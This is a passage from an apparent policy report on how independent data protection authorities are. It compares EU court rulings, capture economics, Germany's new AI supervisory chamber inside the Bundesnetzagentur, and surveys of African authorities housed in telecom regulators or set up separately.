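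- **The office.** The Chancellery supplied the staff and equipment. The staff took technical instructions only from the DPA, but the Chancellery remained their employer and could discipline them. Since the members were part-time, they depended heavily on these people. The Chancellery was also one of the bodies that the DPA had to supervise, and the Court held that this "organisational overlap" was incompatible with independence whether or not it influenced any decision.
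- **The right to information.** The Chancellor could ask about any aspect of the DPA's work at any time. Austria defended this as a link to parliament. The Court objected that the right was unconditional and covered everything.

Austria also pointed out that the DPA's own internal rules gave the managing member's post to a federal official. The Court rejected this argument because the state had to guarantee the DPA's independence, and the DPA could not waive it. The Court did not require a DPA to have its own budget, and allowed it to come under a ministry for accounting purposes as long as the way it was given staff and equipment left it free to act. The GDPR now requires a separate public budget. It also requires that a DPA choose and direct its own staff, which seems to be a response to the Austrian case.

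In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the European Court of Justice considered the reorganisation of a data protection authority. Hungary's parliament had elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, he carried out high-profile investigations into the government's data practices, and in 2011 the government proposed a law that abolished his office. A new authority with a different head replaced it at the start of 2012. Hungary argued that it was free to redesign its institutions, that the new body was independent, and that Jóri had not wanted to lead it.

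The Court agreed that a state may choose and change the form of its DPA, but held that it must let the person in charge serve the full term set by law. Otherwise, every commissioner would work under the threat of removal through reorganisation. The Court ruled against Hungary in April 2014, when only months of Jóri's six-year term remained, so the judgment could restore little of the independence he had lost.

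### Whether this reasoning reaches a telecom regulator

These rulings do not bind African states, but an African court may find them persuasive. A court in southern Africa would have a particular reason to, because the SADC Model Law explains independence as "decision-making power independent of any direct or indirect external influence". This is almost word for word the European Court of Justice's 2010 formula, and the drafters presumably took it from there. Four of the six African countries with a telecom-housed authority belong to SADC, although a model law has force only where a parliament has enacted it.

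The Austrian ruling does not apply directly to a telecom regulator. The Chancellery was the centre of the government, whereas a telecom regulator is usually a separate legal body whose staff do not work for a ministry. When the regulator itself becomes the DPA, as in Malawi and Ethiopia, no outside superior appraises its data protection staff. A lawyer defending these designations could also cite the Hungarian ruling, in which the European Court of Justice left states free to choose their institutional model.

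That defence is much weaker where the government can dismiss the regulator's head or take away its data protection role. The Austrian managing member risked a missed promotion, whereas the director general of Ethiopia's communications authority can, on Yilma's reading, be dismissed by the prime minister. In DR Congo, the minister could take the data protection role away from the telecom regulator if an investigation became inconvenient. If the risk of "prior compliance" was enough to condemn Austria's arrangement, Ethiopia's and DR Congo's would fail the same test.

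The overlap problem also arises when a telecom regulator is the DPA. In Austria, the DPA shared staff with a body it supervised, whereas a telecom regulator that is also the DPA supervises itself. Every DPA does this to some extent, since it holds files on its own employees and on people who complain. But few hold anything like Ethiopia's SIM card register, or would run street cameras like the ones Malawi's regulator has proposed. A court that followed the Austrian ruling would struggle to see a regulator as above suspicion when it judges complaints about such data.

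Designation can also unintentionally extend a minister's access to information. A minister may well have a right under telecom law to reports or documents from the regulator. When parliament adds data protection to the regulator's work, that right could cover complaints against the minister's own department. The Austrian ruling suggests a simple remedy, limiting the right by law to telecom matters.

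The rulings give the least guidance on the regulator's commercial interests. All three governments were defending some form of political influence, and no judge had to consider a DPA whose parent body earned its income from companies under investigation. The German ruling requires DPAs to be free from influence by the firms they supervise, but whether a general interest in those firms' prosperity counts as such influence remains open.

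### Whether two regulators are harder to capture

Economists have a different argument for separate regulators, mainly concerning industry capture. In the model in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999), regulators act in their own interest, but dividing the work between them can still make society better off.

A government may want a good outcome but be unable to observe, for example, a firm's real costs, so it hires a regulator to discover them. The firm earns more if these costs stay hidden, so it can offer the regulator a share of the extra profit for keeping quiet. To prevent this deal, the government must reward an honest report at least as generously as the firm would reward silence, which costs public money.

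When two regulators each have only part of the information about a firm, the firm gains less from bribing either one. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, explain that a regulator who reports honestly makes it harder for the other to strike a deal with the firm. Neither regulator takes this effect into account, but the government benefits from it. Each regulator must also keep its bribe demand low enough that the firm would accept it whatever its circumstances. The government can then secure honesty with a smaller reward.

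Suppose a mobile operator secretly sells its subscribers' location records. If one agency checked both its accounts and its data practices, the operator could bribe that agency to keep the sale secret. If a separate data protection authority oversaw the data practices, bribing the telecom regulator would not guarantee secrecy, because the authority might learn of the sale through a complaint. The operator would have to bribe both agencies, so it would have less reason to bribe either.

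The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the two regulators do not collude, which Aubert and Laffont call the major weakness of this kind of argument. If the regulators colluded perfectly, the government would be no better off than with one. Laffont and Martimort's result also requires regulators to avoid risky offers that some firms would refuse. And the government has to adjust its rewards to take advantage of the split. Otherwise, the operator may face two officials who each want a bribe, which is the usual economic argument against divided regulation.

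More importantly for data protection, the model also assumes that the government is honest and that regulators might be captured by the firms they oversee. The legal case for a separate DPA assumes nearly the reverse, that the government may not be honest and the DPA has to resist it. The model therefore supports separation as a safeguard against capture by phone companies but offers little guidance on capture by ministers. It also applies only to firms that both agencies oversee. A telecom regulator would not have information about a hospital that a separate DPA lacked, so separating the two adds no check there.

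Aubert and Laffont describe one case in which separation worked against the executive. When the United States created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, the Justice Department was already enforcing competition law. One explanation they report is that Congress wanted to end the executive's monopoly on enforcement and expected to control the new agency more easily. On that explanation, the second agency was useful because Congress, rather than the executive, backed it. This favours Ethiopia's original plan, under which the commission would have answered to parliament, over a separate body that answers to the same prime minister as the telecom regulator.

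Aubert and Laffont also set out an argument from the economists Dewatripont and Tirole that does not depend on bribery. If the government can reward an agency only for the decisions it reaches, an agency that has found good reasons for one decision gains nothing by searching for reasons against it. Two agencies with opposite briefs will search on both sides. A regulator whose job is to spread mobile services may look hard for the benefits of a new credit-scoring app but not very hard for ways it misuses customers' messages. A separate DPA, whose job is to protect personal data, would have reason to keep looking for misuse.

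### When a separate authority is weak

Laffont, one of the economists who made the case for separation, was cautious about applying it to poor countries. *Separation of powers and development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001) finds that the conditions that make separation more valuable in developing countries also make it more expensive to carry out. Laffont (2005) treats this as one of the vicious circles of underdevelopment. Aubert and Laffont point to the lack of trained regulators and advise starting with centralised regulation and simple rules, then dividing the work as expertise grows. This advice is close to what the POTRAZ official told MISA Zimbabwe.

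A separate authority can also be too weak to act as a check. Aubert and Laffont give the example of Ukraine's 1995 coal restructuring, which relied on the finance ministry to hold down spending. The ministry had little influence in the cabinet, and the reform was difficult to implement. They conclude that dividing powers does not produce checks and balances if one of the bodies is politically weak. A new DPA with a small treasury grant would often be similarly weak compared with a telecom regulator that collects fees from an entire industry.

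Hungary shows that a strong legal position may not be enough either. Jóri led a separate office, a qualified majority of parliament had elected him, and the law allowed his removal only in narrow circumstances. The government removed him by abolishing the office. A telecom regulator is harder to abolish because the state needs somebody to issue licences and assign radio frequencies, but parliament could still take away its data protection role.

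Argentina's executive weakened the DPA before it existed, according to Eduardo Bertoni, who headed it from 2016 to 2020 and wrote the foreword to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson. In 2000 Congress passed a law under which the president would appoint the director with the Senate's approval. The president vetoed that article, citing the budget, and a year later created the office as a directorate of the justice ministry, whose minister could dismiss the director like any other employee. The law also capped fines at 100,000 pesos, which was then worth 100,000 US dollars but only about 500 after two decades of inflation. Argentina nonetheless persuaded the EU that the office acted independently and obtained a decision that its data protection was adequate, so European standards did little to protect the office.

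The 2017 reform moved Argentina's DPA into the new National Access to Information Agency, which had its own budget and a director whom the president could not dismiss without the agreement of Congress. The DPA gained independence by joining this larger agency, without becoming a separate body. Unlike a telecom regulator, the agency did not depend on licence holders for funding, and its other task, making public bodies release their records, also required it to challenge the government.

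## The case for a protected unit inside a larger regulator

Argentina made its data protection authority more independent by moving it into a larger agency, because the law protected it there. Some governments hope for the same result inside a regulator that also has technical and economic duties. They keep one agency, with its specialists, inspectors and payroll, and assign the decisions a minister would most want to influence to a protected unit. Neither the rest of the agency nor the ministry may direct that unit's decisions.

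The clearest recent example is a unit in Germany. It deals with AI, not data protection, which remains with Germany's separate DPAs. But EU law requires the unit to be as independent as a DPA, so the dispute over it is largely about whether a telecom regulator can contain a body that independent.

### Germany's AI chamber

Germany's AI law, KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, the market surveillance authority for AI wherever the law names no other body. The financial supervisor BaFin covers AI in lending and insurance, existing product regulators cover AI inside products such as medical devices, and state media authorities cover its use in journalism. The Bundesnetzagentur covers most other uses, including AI in schools, worker management and critical infrastructure, and runs the national complaints office.

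The law creates an AI market surveillance chamber within the agency to oversee the uses of AI in which the state has most power over individuals. It covers high-risk AI systems used in policing, migration, asylum, border control, courts and elections. It also covers high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, when authorities use them for those purposes.

The final text, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), gives the chamber three members, the Bundesnetzagentur's president as chair and its two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The chamber acts "completely independently", must be free of direct and indirect outside influence, and may neither seek nor accept instructions. It reports every year to the Bundestag, the elected house of parliament, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.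 Parliament amended other parts of the government's bill but left this clause unchanged.

The chamber has its own office and borrows people and equipment from the agency. While employees work for the chamber, they answer only to its members. The government explained in its bill, which the Bundestag published, that the chamber should handle cases from start to finish, so that it could open investigations itself instead of only ruling on files others had prepared. The chamber is modelled on the agency's ruling chambers, small panels that already decide regulatory cases such as disputes between network operators.

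### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets two standards of independence. Article 70 requires all market surveillance authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Article 74(8) is stricter and applies only to the sensitive uses that Germany gave to the chamber. For these, a member state must choose either a data protection authority or another authority designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice.

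The stricter rule makes sense because most users of these systems are public authorities. If the federal police buy face recognition software, for example, the buyer is part of the same government that would normally supervise the regulator.

Articles 41 to 44 contain much more than a ban on instructions. The table compares their main conditions with KI-MIG.

| Condition in Directive 2016/680 | The AI chamber under KI-MIG |
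|---|---|
| No outside influence and no instructions | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Members with the necessary expertise, particularly in data protection | No such requirement; members sit because they run the agency |
| Terms of at least four years, and dismissal only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the post | No provision; the agency's own statute governs its leaders' terms |
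| No incompatible occupation | Members also run the rest of the agency |
| Its own staff, whom it chooses and directs | Borrowed staff, under its exclusive direction while they work for it |
| A separate, public annual budget | No provision |

The government argued that an "authority" in Article 74(8) need not be a free-standing institution, so a member state can place an independent body inside an existing agency as long as nobody can instruct or supervise it. This argument deals with the first row of the table but is less persuasive for the others, which concern who the members are and what they depend on. The European Court of Justice's ruling on Austria's DPA had already treated freedom from instructions as only part of independence.

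### Why Germany passed over its data protection authorities

Choosing the DPAs would have avoided this argument, since they already meet the conditions. The government gave three reasons against it.

It argued that dividing the work would blur responsibilities and leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to contact. That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law, which divides market surveillance among BaFin, the product regulators, the media authorities and the 16 Länder. The AI authorities will also still need to coordinate with the DPAs, even though the DPAs were not chosen for the role. The bill budgets about €498,000 a year for the federal data protection commissioner's cooperation with the AI authorities.

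The government also feared that different authorities would interpret the AI Act differently. It noted that DPAs concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, whereas the AI Act also aims to set uniform market rules that encourage innovation. That is a good reason not to put DPAs in charge of AI in lifts or toys, but a weaker one for police and asylum systems, which have a special rule in the AI Act because of the danger to fundamental rights.

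The best reason to put the unit inside a larger regulator is the shortage of AI specialists. Several authorities would compete for the same few people, and each would have to build up its own expertise. But the law partly solves this problem by creating a competence centre in the Bundesnetzagentur that lends expertise on difficult cases to any authority with duties under KI-MIG. A DPA responsible for police AI could therefore have used it too.

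The government rejected a single new national AI agency mainly because setting one up would take too long, and the EU's deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, presented the decision as a refusal to create an "additional bureaucratic authority", according to *EU AI Act Implementation* (2026). Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the telecom regulator the "logical choice" in the firm's *AI Act*, because it already enforces the EU's Digital Services Act on online platforms. The industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) welcomed the chamber as a specialised and organisationally independent body that could make enforcement more uniform.

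Officials in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe made much the same case for designating their telecom regulators. Unlike them, the German government also had to explain how it would protect the sensitive decisions, because EU law required it to.

### The objections

Germany's state DPAs criticised their exclusion a week before the ministry published its first draft in September 2025. Heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports that they also asked for supervision of the particularly sensitive systems. Sombetzki's response to the draft for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (2025), called for independent and competent oversight of how the state uses high-risk AI. The group also wanted a compulsory register of AI systems in public authorities, but parliament did not include one. Without a register, people may never learn that a public body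 has used AI on them, and so may never complain to the chamber.

The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder at federal level, made the most serious legal objection. In its opinion of 27 March 2026 (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026), it doubted that a chamber of Bundesnetzagentur members could meet Articles 41 to 44. It asked the government to consider involving the DPAs to avoid infringement proceedings by the European Commission. The government replied briefly that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that its solution did not breach EU law and that the chamber met the requirements, but it did not go through the conditions one by one.

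The opposition in parliament focused on who would sit in the chamber. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Left party argued that the chamber and the agency's leadership were the same people and that this probably breached the AI Act. The Greens proposed organising the chamber like the independent office that enforces the Digital Services Act, which is also inside the Bundesnetzagentur but has its own head. The committee rejected their motion, and the governing parties passed the law in June 2026 against the votes of all three opposition parties.

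The Left has identified a real weakness. The rest of the agency cannot give the chamber orders, but the chamber consists of the people who run the rest of the agency. They deal with ministries over telecoms, post and energy, and the government has a say in whether they are reappointed. A president who hopes for reappointment may hesitate to order the interior ministry's police to switch off a system, even though no minister can instruct the president to hold back. The Court called this kind of anticipation "prior compliance" in its 2010 ruling on Germany's data protection authorities.

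The Greens' proposal would have removed much of this risk at little cost. A head with no other duties in the agency could still have used its staff, so keeping the chamber as it is and creating a new institution were not the only options.

### Where the chamber's powers stop

The chamber's independence is worth only as much as its powers, and these have several gaps.

The largest limit on the chamber's remit comes from German federalism. The Länder run most of the country's police, and KI-MIG leaves the supervision of AI in their public bodies to authorities that each Land chooses. The federal government believes the constitution forbids a federal agency from supervising a Land's public bodies. The chamber will therefore mainly oversee federal bodies, such as the federal police and the asylum office, and companies that sell such systems. A company that supplies a state police force may also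 have to deal with that state's authority, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out. The Länder must also meet Article 74(8), so the question of independence could arise again in up to 16 Länder.

The chamber also cannot review individual uses of remote biometric identification or the orders that authorise them. It can examine whether a face recognition system is accurate enough and has the right documentation, but the courts and whoever authorises the search decide whether the police should have used it to look for a particular suspect.

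When the chamber finds a breach by a public body, it must notify the body's supervising authority and let that authority comment before taking action. It may skip this step in an emergency or where the public interest requires, but not if the body is a law enforcement authority. A finding against the federal police would therefore always go to the interior ministry first. The ministry cannot veto the action, but it can prepare its defence or settle the problem internally. The law also exempts public bodies from fines, so the chamber has to rely on orders.

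Outside the chamber's field, a ministry can have even more influence. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before using its enforcement powers. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. The government justified this by the federal tax administration's constitutional position. It also said that the agency could investigate without permission and that the ministry would have to act impartially. Even so, a ministry can end up judging its own tax offices, which the chamber exists to prevent elsewhere.

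### Two European rulings on multi-purpose regulators

The European Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the chamber, but it has considered two comparable disputes about regulators with several jobs.

The first case came from Spain. In 2013 the Spanish parliament merged the telecom regulator, the competition authority and the regulators for energy, post and other sectors into a single body, the CNMC. As a result, the telecom regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, lost their posts before their terms had ended. They sued, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the European court whether EU telecom law allowed this.

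In its 2016 judgment in case C-424/15, the Court held that a state may merge its telecom regulator into a larger body if the new body is competent, independent, impartial and transparent in its telecom work, and if people can appeal effectively against its decisions. The national court must check whether the new body meets these requirements. The Court also held that a merger does not by itself justify ending the terms of the regulator's leaders early. EU law allowed their dismissal only if they no longer met conditions that national law had set in advance, and Spain had no rules to ensure that the reorganisation would not damage their independence.

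The judgment supports a protected unit because it rejects the view that independence requires a separate institution. A government that cannot instruct a unit may still try to remove its members by reorganising the regulator. Just as importantly, the Court barred this for telecom regulators, as it had for DPAs in the Hungarian case. It did not forbid the merger or require Spain to keep the old regulator.

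The second ruling concerned the Bundesnetzagentur itself, in its role as energy regulator. EU electricity and gas directives make national regulators responsible for setting network charges or the methods for calculating them. German law allowed the federal government to set many of these methods by regulation, and the agency had to apply them. The European Commission took Germany to court.

Germany argued that the agency remained free to decide each case and that such regulations were general law, not instructions. It added that in a democracy, elected institutions should settle questions of this importance. In *Commission v Germany* of 2021 (case C-718/18), the Court rejected these arguments. It held that the directives reserved the decisions for the regulator, which had to take them without instructions from any public or private body. It also repeated its 2010 reasoning about DPAs, that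 political appointments and court review keep an independent regulator democratically accountable. Germany changed its energy law at the end of 2023 so that the agency now sets most of these rules itself.

This ruling shows how a government could get round a protected unit without intervening in its cases. A minister who cannot tell the unit to drop an investigation might issue a regulation that defines "adequate safeguards" so loosely that there is nothing left to investigate. KI-MIG gives ministers no such power over the chamber's work. The digital ministry can make regulations under the law only about the sandboxes in which the agency lets companies test AI systems. Many data protection laws restrict ministers less. In Malawi, for instance, the minister makes the regulations on fees.

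Together, the two rulings suggest that the Court would accept the chamber's location inside the agency and look closely at its members. They do not settle whether the chamber is lawful, because both applied directives for particular industries, and a case about the chamber would depend on the AI Act and the police data directive.

### Singapore's commission without a wall

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission is not a protected unit. The Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, acts as the commission and also promotes both industries. The commissioner comes from within the public service, and IMDA's chief executive has held the post. No clause separates decisions on personal data from IMDA's other work.

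The commission has nonetheless imposed substantial fines. After hackers stole the records of about 1.5 million patients from the health group SingHealth in 2018, it fined the group and its technology provider, both publicly owned, a total of one million Singapore dollars. The case is evidence that a telecom regulator can act against organisations close to the state.

But Singapore's law does not apply to public agencies. Ministries, the police and the tax office follow separate government rules on data, which the commission does not enforce. SingHealth fell under the law because it was a company. The commission therefore never has to order the government to stop doing something, which is the task Germany built its chamber for.

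For most African countries, the Singaporean model would work only if they also copied its exemption for government. Malawi, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe have adopted Singapore's institutional arrangement but given their telecom regulators authority over public bodies, which is a much more sensitive mandate. Exempting the government would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the protection people most need when a state agency uses AI to decide who gets a benefit or a visa.

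### What such a unit needs from parliaments and courts

A parliament that wanted a protected unit inside its telecom regulator could correct most of Germany's omissions by statute. It could give the unit's members fixed terms of their own and no role in licensing, approve the unit's funding as a separate line in the regulator's budget, and let the members choose their staff. None of this requires a second payroll or head office, so most of the savings would remain.

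Protecting staff from career pressure is more difficult. Employees who answer only to the chamber today may move to another department next year, where someone else will decide on their promotion. In the Austrian case, the court objected to a similar tie between the DPA's managing official and the Chancellery. In a telecom regulator the pressure is commercial as well as political, because an investigator who has just recommended a fine against the largest mobile operator may next work for the managers who negotiate with that operator. A small country can reduce the problem by giving a few investigators permanent posts in the unit, though this reduces the flexibility that makes the model attractive.

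A regulator's general attitude can also influence a protected unit. On the day KI-MIG came into force, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described itself as an "enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem", and its president, Klaus Müller, promised both to protect basic rights and to promote innovation. Müller also chairs the chamber, where the conflict between these aims is milder because it oversees police forces rather than start-ups. But a data protection unit in a telecom regulator would spend much of its time on companies that the rest of the agency wants to see grow.

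A legal guarantee is useful only if somebody can enforce it in court. In the Spanish case, the two officials who lost their posts sued. In the energy case, the European Commission sued, and it could do the same over the AI chamber. Few African regulators have an outside body with a similar power to sue and a record of using it. A national law would therefore have to let dismissed members challenge their removal, and let complainants argue that the unit that rejected their case was not independent. Judges would also need to act quickly, because Hungary's commissioner won when his term was almost over.

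Parliaments can notice problems that never reach a court if they know what to look for. The Bundestag will have the chamber's annual reports, and its digital committee has agreed to consult outside experts on the law every six months. The government must also evaluate the new supervisory structure by the end of January 2028 and again by July 2029. The law's list of points to consider in the second evaluation includes whether companies find the structure practical and encouraging for innovation, whether the authorities have enough staff and money, and whether they cooperate well, but it does not include the chamber's independence.

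## Whether separate authorities in Africa are more independent

Critics of data protection authorities housed in telecom regulators usually have in mind an alternative with secure funding, a protected head and no minister giving it orders. Few African countries have such a body. Most of the continent's separate authorities depend on the government for appointments or money, and often both, so a parliament deciding where to put data protection has to choose between imperfect institutions. The evidence on how independent the separate authorities are comes mainly from surveys of statutes, whose results depend heavily on how each survey defines independence.

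### What the surveys counted

*How independent are African data protection authorities?*, a short analysis on the consultancy ALT Advisory's website Data Protection Africa, reports that 36 African countries had data protection laws in June 2023, all of which provided for a data protection authority (DPA). The analysis treats a DPA as structurally independent if it is not part of another public body and does not take instructions from one. Only 16 met both conditions. The other 20 either clearly failed or had laws too unclear to judge.

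The funding figures are harder to interpret. In 24 of the 36 countries the DPA receives funds from the state budget or a related legislative body, and in 22 it can take outside funding or earn its own income, so in at least ten it can draw on both. State funding may be steady, but the government can withhold it. The law protects the head of the DPA against undue removal in 11 countries, does not in another 11, and is ambiguous in the remaining 14.

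By then only Côte d'Ivoire, Zimbabwe and Eswatini had a data protection authority (DPA) housed in the telecom regulator. Even if all three were among the 20 countries that fell short, most of the 20 had put data protection elsewhere. But the count is not evidence that separate authorities decide more freely, because a DPA inside another body automatically fails the test, whatever it does in practice.

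*Data Protection Authorities in Africa* (Babalola and Sesan, 2021), a report for the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, covers 30 countries. It leaves out Malawi, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, which had only bills at the time. The report does not judge whether the authorities are independent, but it ends with yes-or-no answers about 20 of them, a few of which had not yet started work. According to those answers, nine take directives from ministers and only eight have an independent budget. One of the 20 is ARTCI, Côte d'Ivoire's telecom regulator, so its answers can be compared with those for the other authorities, although the report does not do this.

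| Babalola and Sesan's question | Côte d'Ivoire (telecom regulator) | South Africa | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the president alone appoint or nominate the board? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does the DPA report to a ministry? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it take directives from ministers? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the president remove the board without parliament? | No | No | No | Yes |
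| Does it have an independent budget? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does the law provide for its independence? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a conflict of interest likely? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On these answers, the telecom regulator has more formal independence than Ghana's separate commission and does better than Kenya's on ministerial control and funding. This is the best evidence in any of the surveys for housing a DPA in a telecom regulator, but it comes from one country and the answers are not very reliable. Babalola and Sesan credit Tunisia's DPA with an independent budget, but in their country profile they describe that budget as part of the human rights ministry's. They record no legal provision on independence in Mauritius, although Abdulrauf notes that the 2017 Act requires the office to act "with complete independence and impartiality". They find a likely conflict of interest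 in 15 of the 20 authorities, so that answer does little to distinguish regulators that license phone companies from those that do not.

Newer counts show more about the spread of data protection laws and authorities in Africa than about the authorities' independence. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) reports that 44 countries had data protection laws by April 2026 and 37 had a working authority. These totals need some caution because CIPIT also counts seven countries without a general law, which leaves three of its 54 unexplained. MyJoyOnline reports new laws in Djibouti and The Gambia in 2025 and in Burundi in January 2026. A working authority may still take orders from a minister, which CIPIT's totals do not cover.

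Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) address the question more directly in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*. Three researchers separately read each of the 20 African laws available in English in March 2024. Their agreement score, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.77 after they discussed their answers and required a specific passage of law for every "yes". They conclude that 16 of the laws create independent authorities and four give the role to an existing body: the telecom regulators of Malawi, Zimbabwe and Eswatini, and Rwanda's cybersecurity agency.

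The 16 must therefore include Côte d'Ivoire, where the authority is the telecom regulator, and Uganda, where it is an office inside the national IT agency. "Independent" here seems to mean little more than that the law provides for an authority. Raji and colleagues do not test whether the 16 are freer than the four.

### Abdulrauf's four classes

Abdulrauf covers fewer countries than these surveys but reads their laws more closely. He sorts the laws into four classes by how many international standards on independence they contain, with the GDPR as his main yardstick. Robust laws contain most of the standards, moderate laws contain fewer, and minimalist laws declare the DPA independent but add almost nothing. The extreme class covers countries whose laws do not provide for independence at all or that have no separate supervisory body. He concentrates on English-speaking Africa because he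 considers translations of laws written in French unreliable.

| Country | Class | Main protection in the law | Control left to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Robust | The regulator is "subject only to the Constitution and to the law"; the National Assembly recommends members and must support any removal | Full-time members need the justice minister's consent for other paid work; the regulator must consult the finance minister on staff |
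| Kenya | Moderate | The National Assembly approves the president's choice of commissioner, who has a six-year term and defined grounds for removal | The Public Service Commission helps to choose the commissioner and staff |
| Ghana | Minimalist | The commission may investigate complaints in the way it considers fair | The president appoints the board and director alone; the minister may issue policy directives |
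| Uganda | Extreme | The director must have integrity and relevant qualifications | The office sits under the national IT agency and reports to its board |
| Zimbabwe | Extreme | None | The telecom regulator exercises the DPA's powers |

The boundary of Abdulrauf's extreme class is questionable. Ghana's Act of 2012 never mentions the commission's independence, so by his definition Ghana could belong in that class. He presumably places it higher because its commission is a separate body. Zimbabwe would stay in the extreme class even if its parliament gave POTRAZ a protected director and a separate budget, because every country without a separate body belongs there by definition. Abdulrauf's reason is that he thinks a DPA can hardly be independent once it is part of another body. But his classes cannot be used as evidence for that view, because it is built into their definition.

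The classes are more useful for comparing separate authorities. South Africa's parliament controls who joins and leaves the regulator, whereas Ghana's president can fill the commission without consulting anyone. A legislature that rejects its telecom regulator and copies Ghana's Act creates a separate office with very little protection. Abdulrauf thinks only South Africa's law is comprehensive enough to serve as a model, though he objects to the two ministerial powers in it.

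### How governments keep control of separate authorities

Ghana's Data Protection Commission is separate from the telecom regulator, the National Communications Authority, but the regulator has a representative on the commission's board, as does the communications ministry. The minister can also issue directives to the commission. In early 2026 the minister, Samuel Nartey George, announced at a conference in Accra that he would soon issue a policy directive requiring the commission to fine organisations that had not registered or complied, according to News Ghana's *Ghana Issues Fines Warning as Data Enforcement Era Begins*.

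That directive would increase enforcement, which people whose data is at risk might welcome. The Act also limits directives to matters of policy, which should rule out an order to drop a particular case. But a minister who decides when fines begin probably has some influence over who is fined. The minister also sets the commission's wider agenda. The Information Services Department's *Communication Minister Charges New Data Protection Board to Deliver National Governance Framework* reports that he told the new board at its swearing-in to start work on a framework that fits the government's AI strategy.

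Ghana's government plans to replace the 2012 Act and was still developing the bill in March, according to Marfo's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI, cross-border data* (2026). Section 5 of an existing draft, the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Data Protection Bill, 2025* (2025), forbids anyone, including the government, to direct, control or pressure the new authority. This is a large improvement on the 2012 Act, which does not mention independence.

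Other sections of the draft weaken the promise. The president appoints the whole board and may dismiss a member by letter, without having to give a reason. The minister approves the members' allowances. The draft keeps a section on ministerial directives, and the communications ministry and the telecom regulator keep their seats on the board. The regulator's seat could matter in practice, because the draft lets the authority order other regulators to suspend or cancel licences. If it wanted the National Communications Authority to suspend a mobile operator's licence, one of that regulator's own directors would be on the board. Members must withdraw from any matter in which they have an interest, though it is unclear whether this covers their employer's interests.

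Botswana has changed its law more thoroughly. Its 2018 Act never took effect because ministerial orders kept postponing the start, as Tsebee, Owoyemi and colleagues explain in *Understanding Botswana's New Data Protection Act*. These orders prevented the commission from enforcing the Act without any minister having to give it an instruction.

The replacement, Botswana's *Data Protection Act* (2024), took effect on 14 January 2025. It requires "complete operational independence", forbids the commission's staff to seek or take instructions from anyone, and protects investigations from outside direction. The commissioner has a renewable five-year term and can be removed only for inability to do the job, gross misconduct or incompetence. The fixed term and the requirement of complete independence were new, according to CIPIT's *Understanding Botswana’s 2018 and 2024 Data Protection Acts*, so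 older accounts of ministerial control in Botswana no longer describe the law.

The commission still depends on the government in some ways. It remains a public office under the Public Service Act, similar to the civil service ties that the European Court of Justice criticised in Austria. The president appoints the commissioner on a minister's advice. *New Botswana Data Protection Act*, by the southern African press freedom group MISA, argues that this appointment process could undermine the guarantee of independence and that parliament and the public should help choose the commissioner.

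Funding gives governments a less visible form of control over regulators, in countries with good laws as well as bad ones. Abdulrauf reads South Africa's Act as letting parliament set the regulator's funds independently of the executive, while MISA Zimbabwe says the funds come through the justice ministry. Both could be right if parliament votes the money as part of the ministry's budget, which would also explain why Babalola and Sesan record no independent budget. The regulator received R27 million for 2018/19 and expected the same the following year, when it was due to become fully operational. Raji and colleagues note that it has nevertheless sanctioned the justice department, so dependence on a ministry's budget does not always prevent action against that ministry.

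Other authorities depend more heavily on government for money. In Tanzania the minister can order the DPA's board to change its budget estimates (Mganyizi 2023, *Assessment of Independence of Regulatory Structures Governing Data Protection and Privacy*). *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions a lawsuit against Nigeria's government for failing to fund its DPA, and a complaint from the authority in Mauritius that a budget cut had left it unable to work effectively. Kenya's data commissioner gets money through the ICT ministry, and a report covered by Financial Fortune Media recommends that parliament separate the office from that ministry. Gbenga Sesan, quoted by Abdulrauf, contrasts a DPA that has its own place in the national budget with one funded through a ministry: "If you get your money from the ministry, you have no power."

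A separate authority has little protection from government influence if a ministry funds it and the president appoints its head. A telecom regulator with its own income from the industry is better placed to be independent.

### Lesotho's missing commission

A government can also avoid a troublesome DPA by never appointing one. According to Cenfri, Lesotho has still not appointed its commission. In 2021, Babalola and Sesan's sheet gave only the commission's name.

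Yet Lesotho does well when researchers look only at the statute. According to Raji and colleagues, its law is among those that provide for a DPA, compliance audits, private claims for compensation and jurisdiction over foreign companies. With no commission in place, nobody can carry out the audits, and a person can try to sue but cannot ask for an investigation first.

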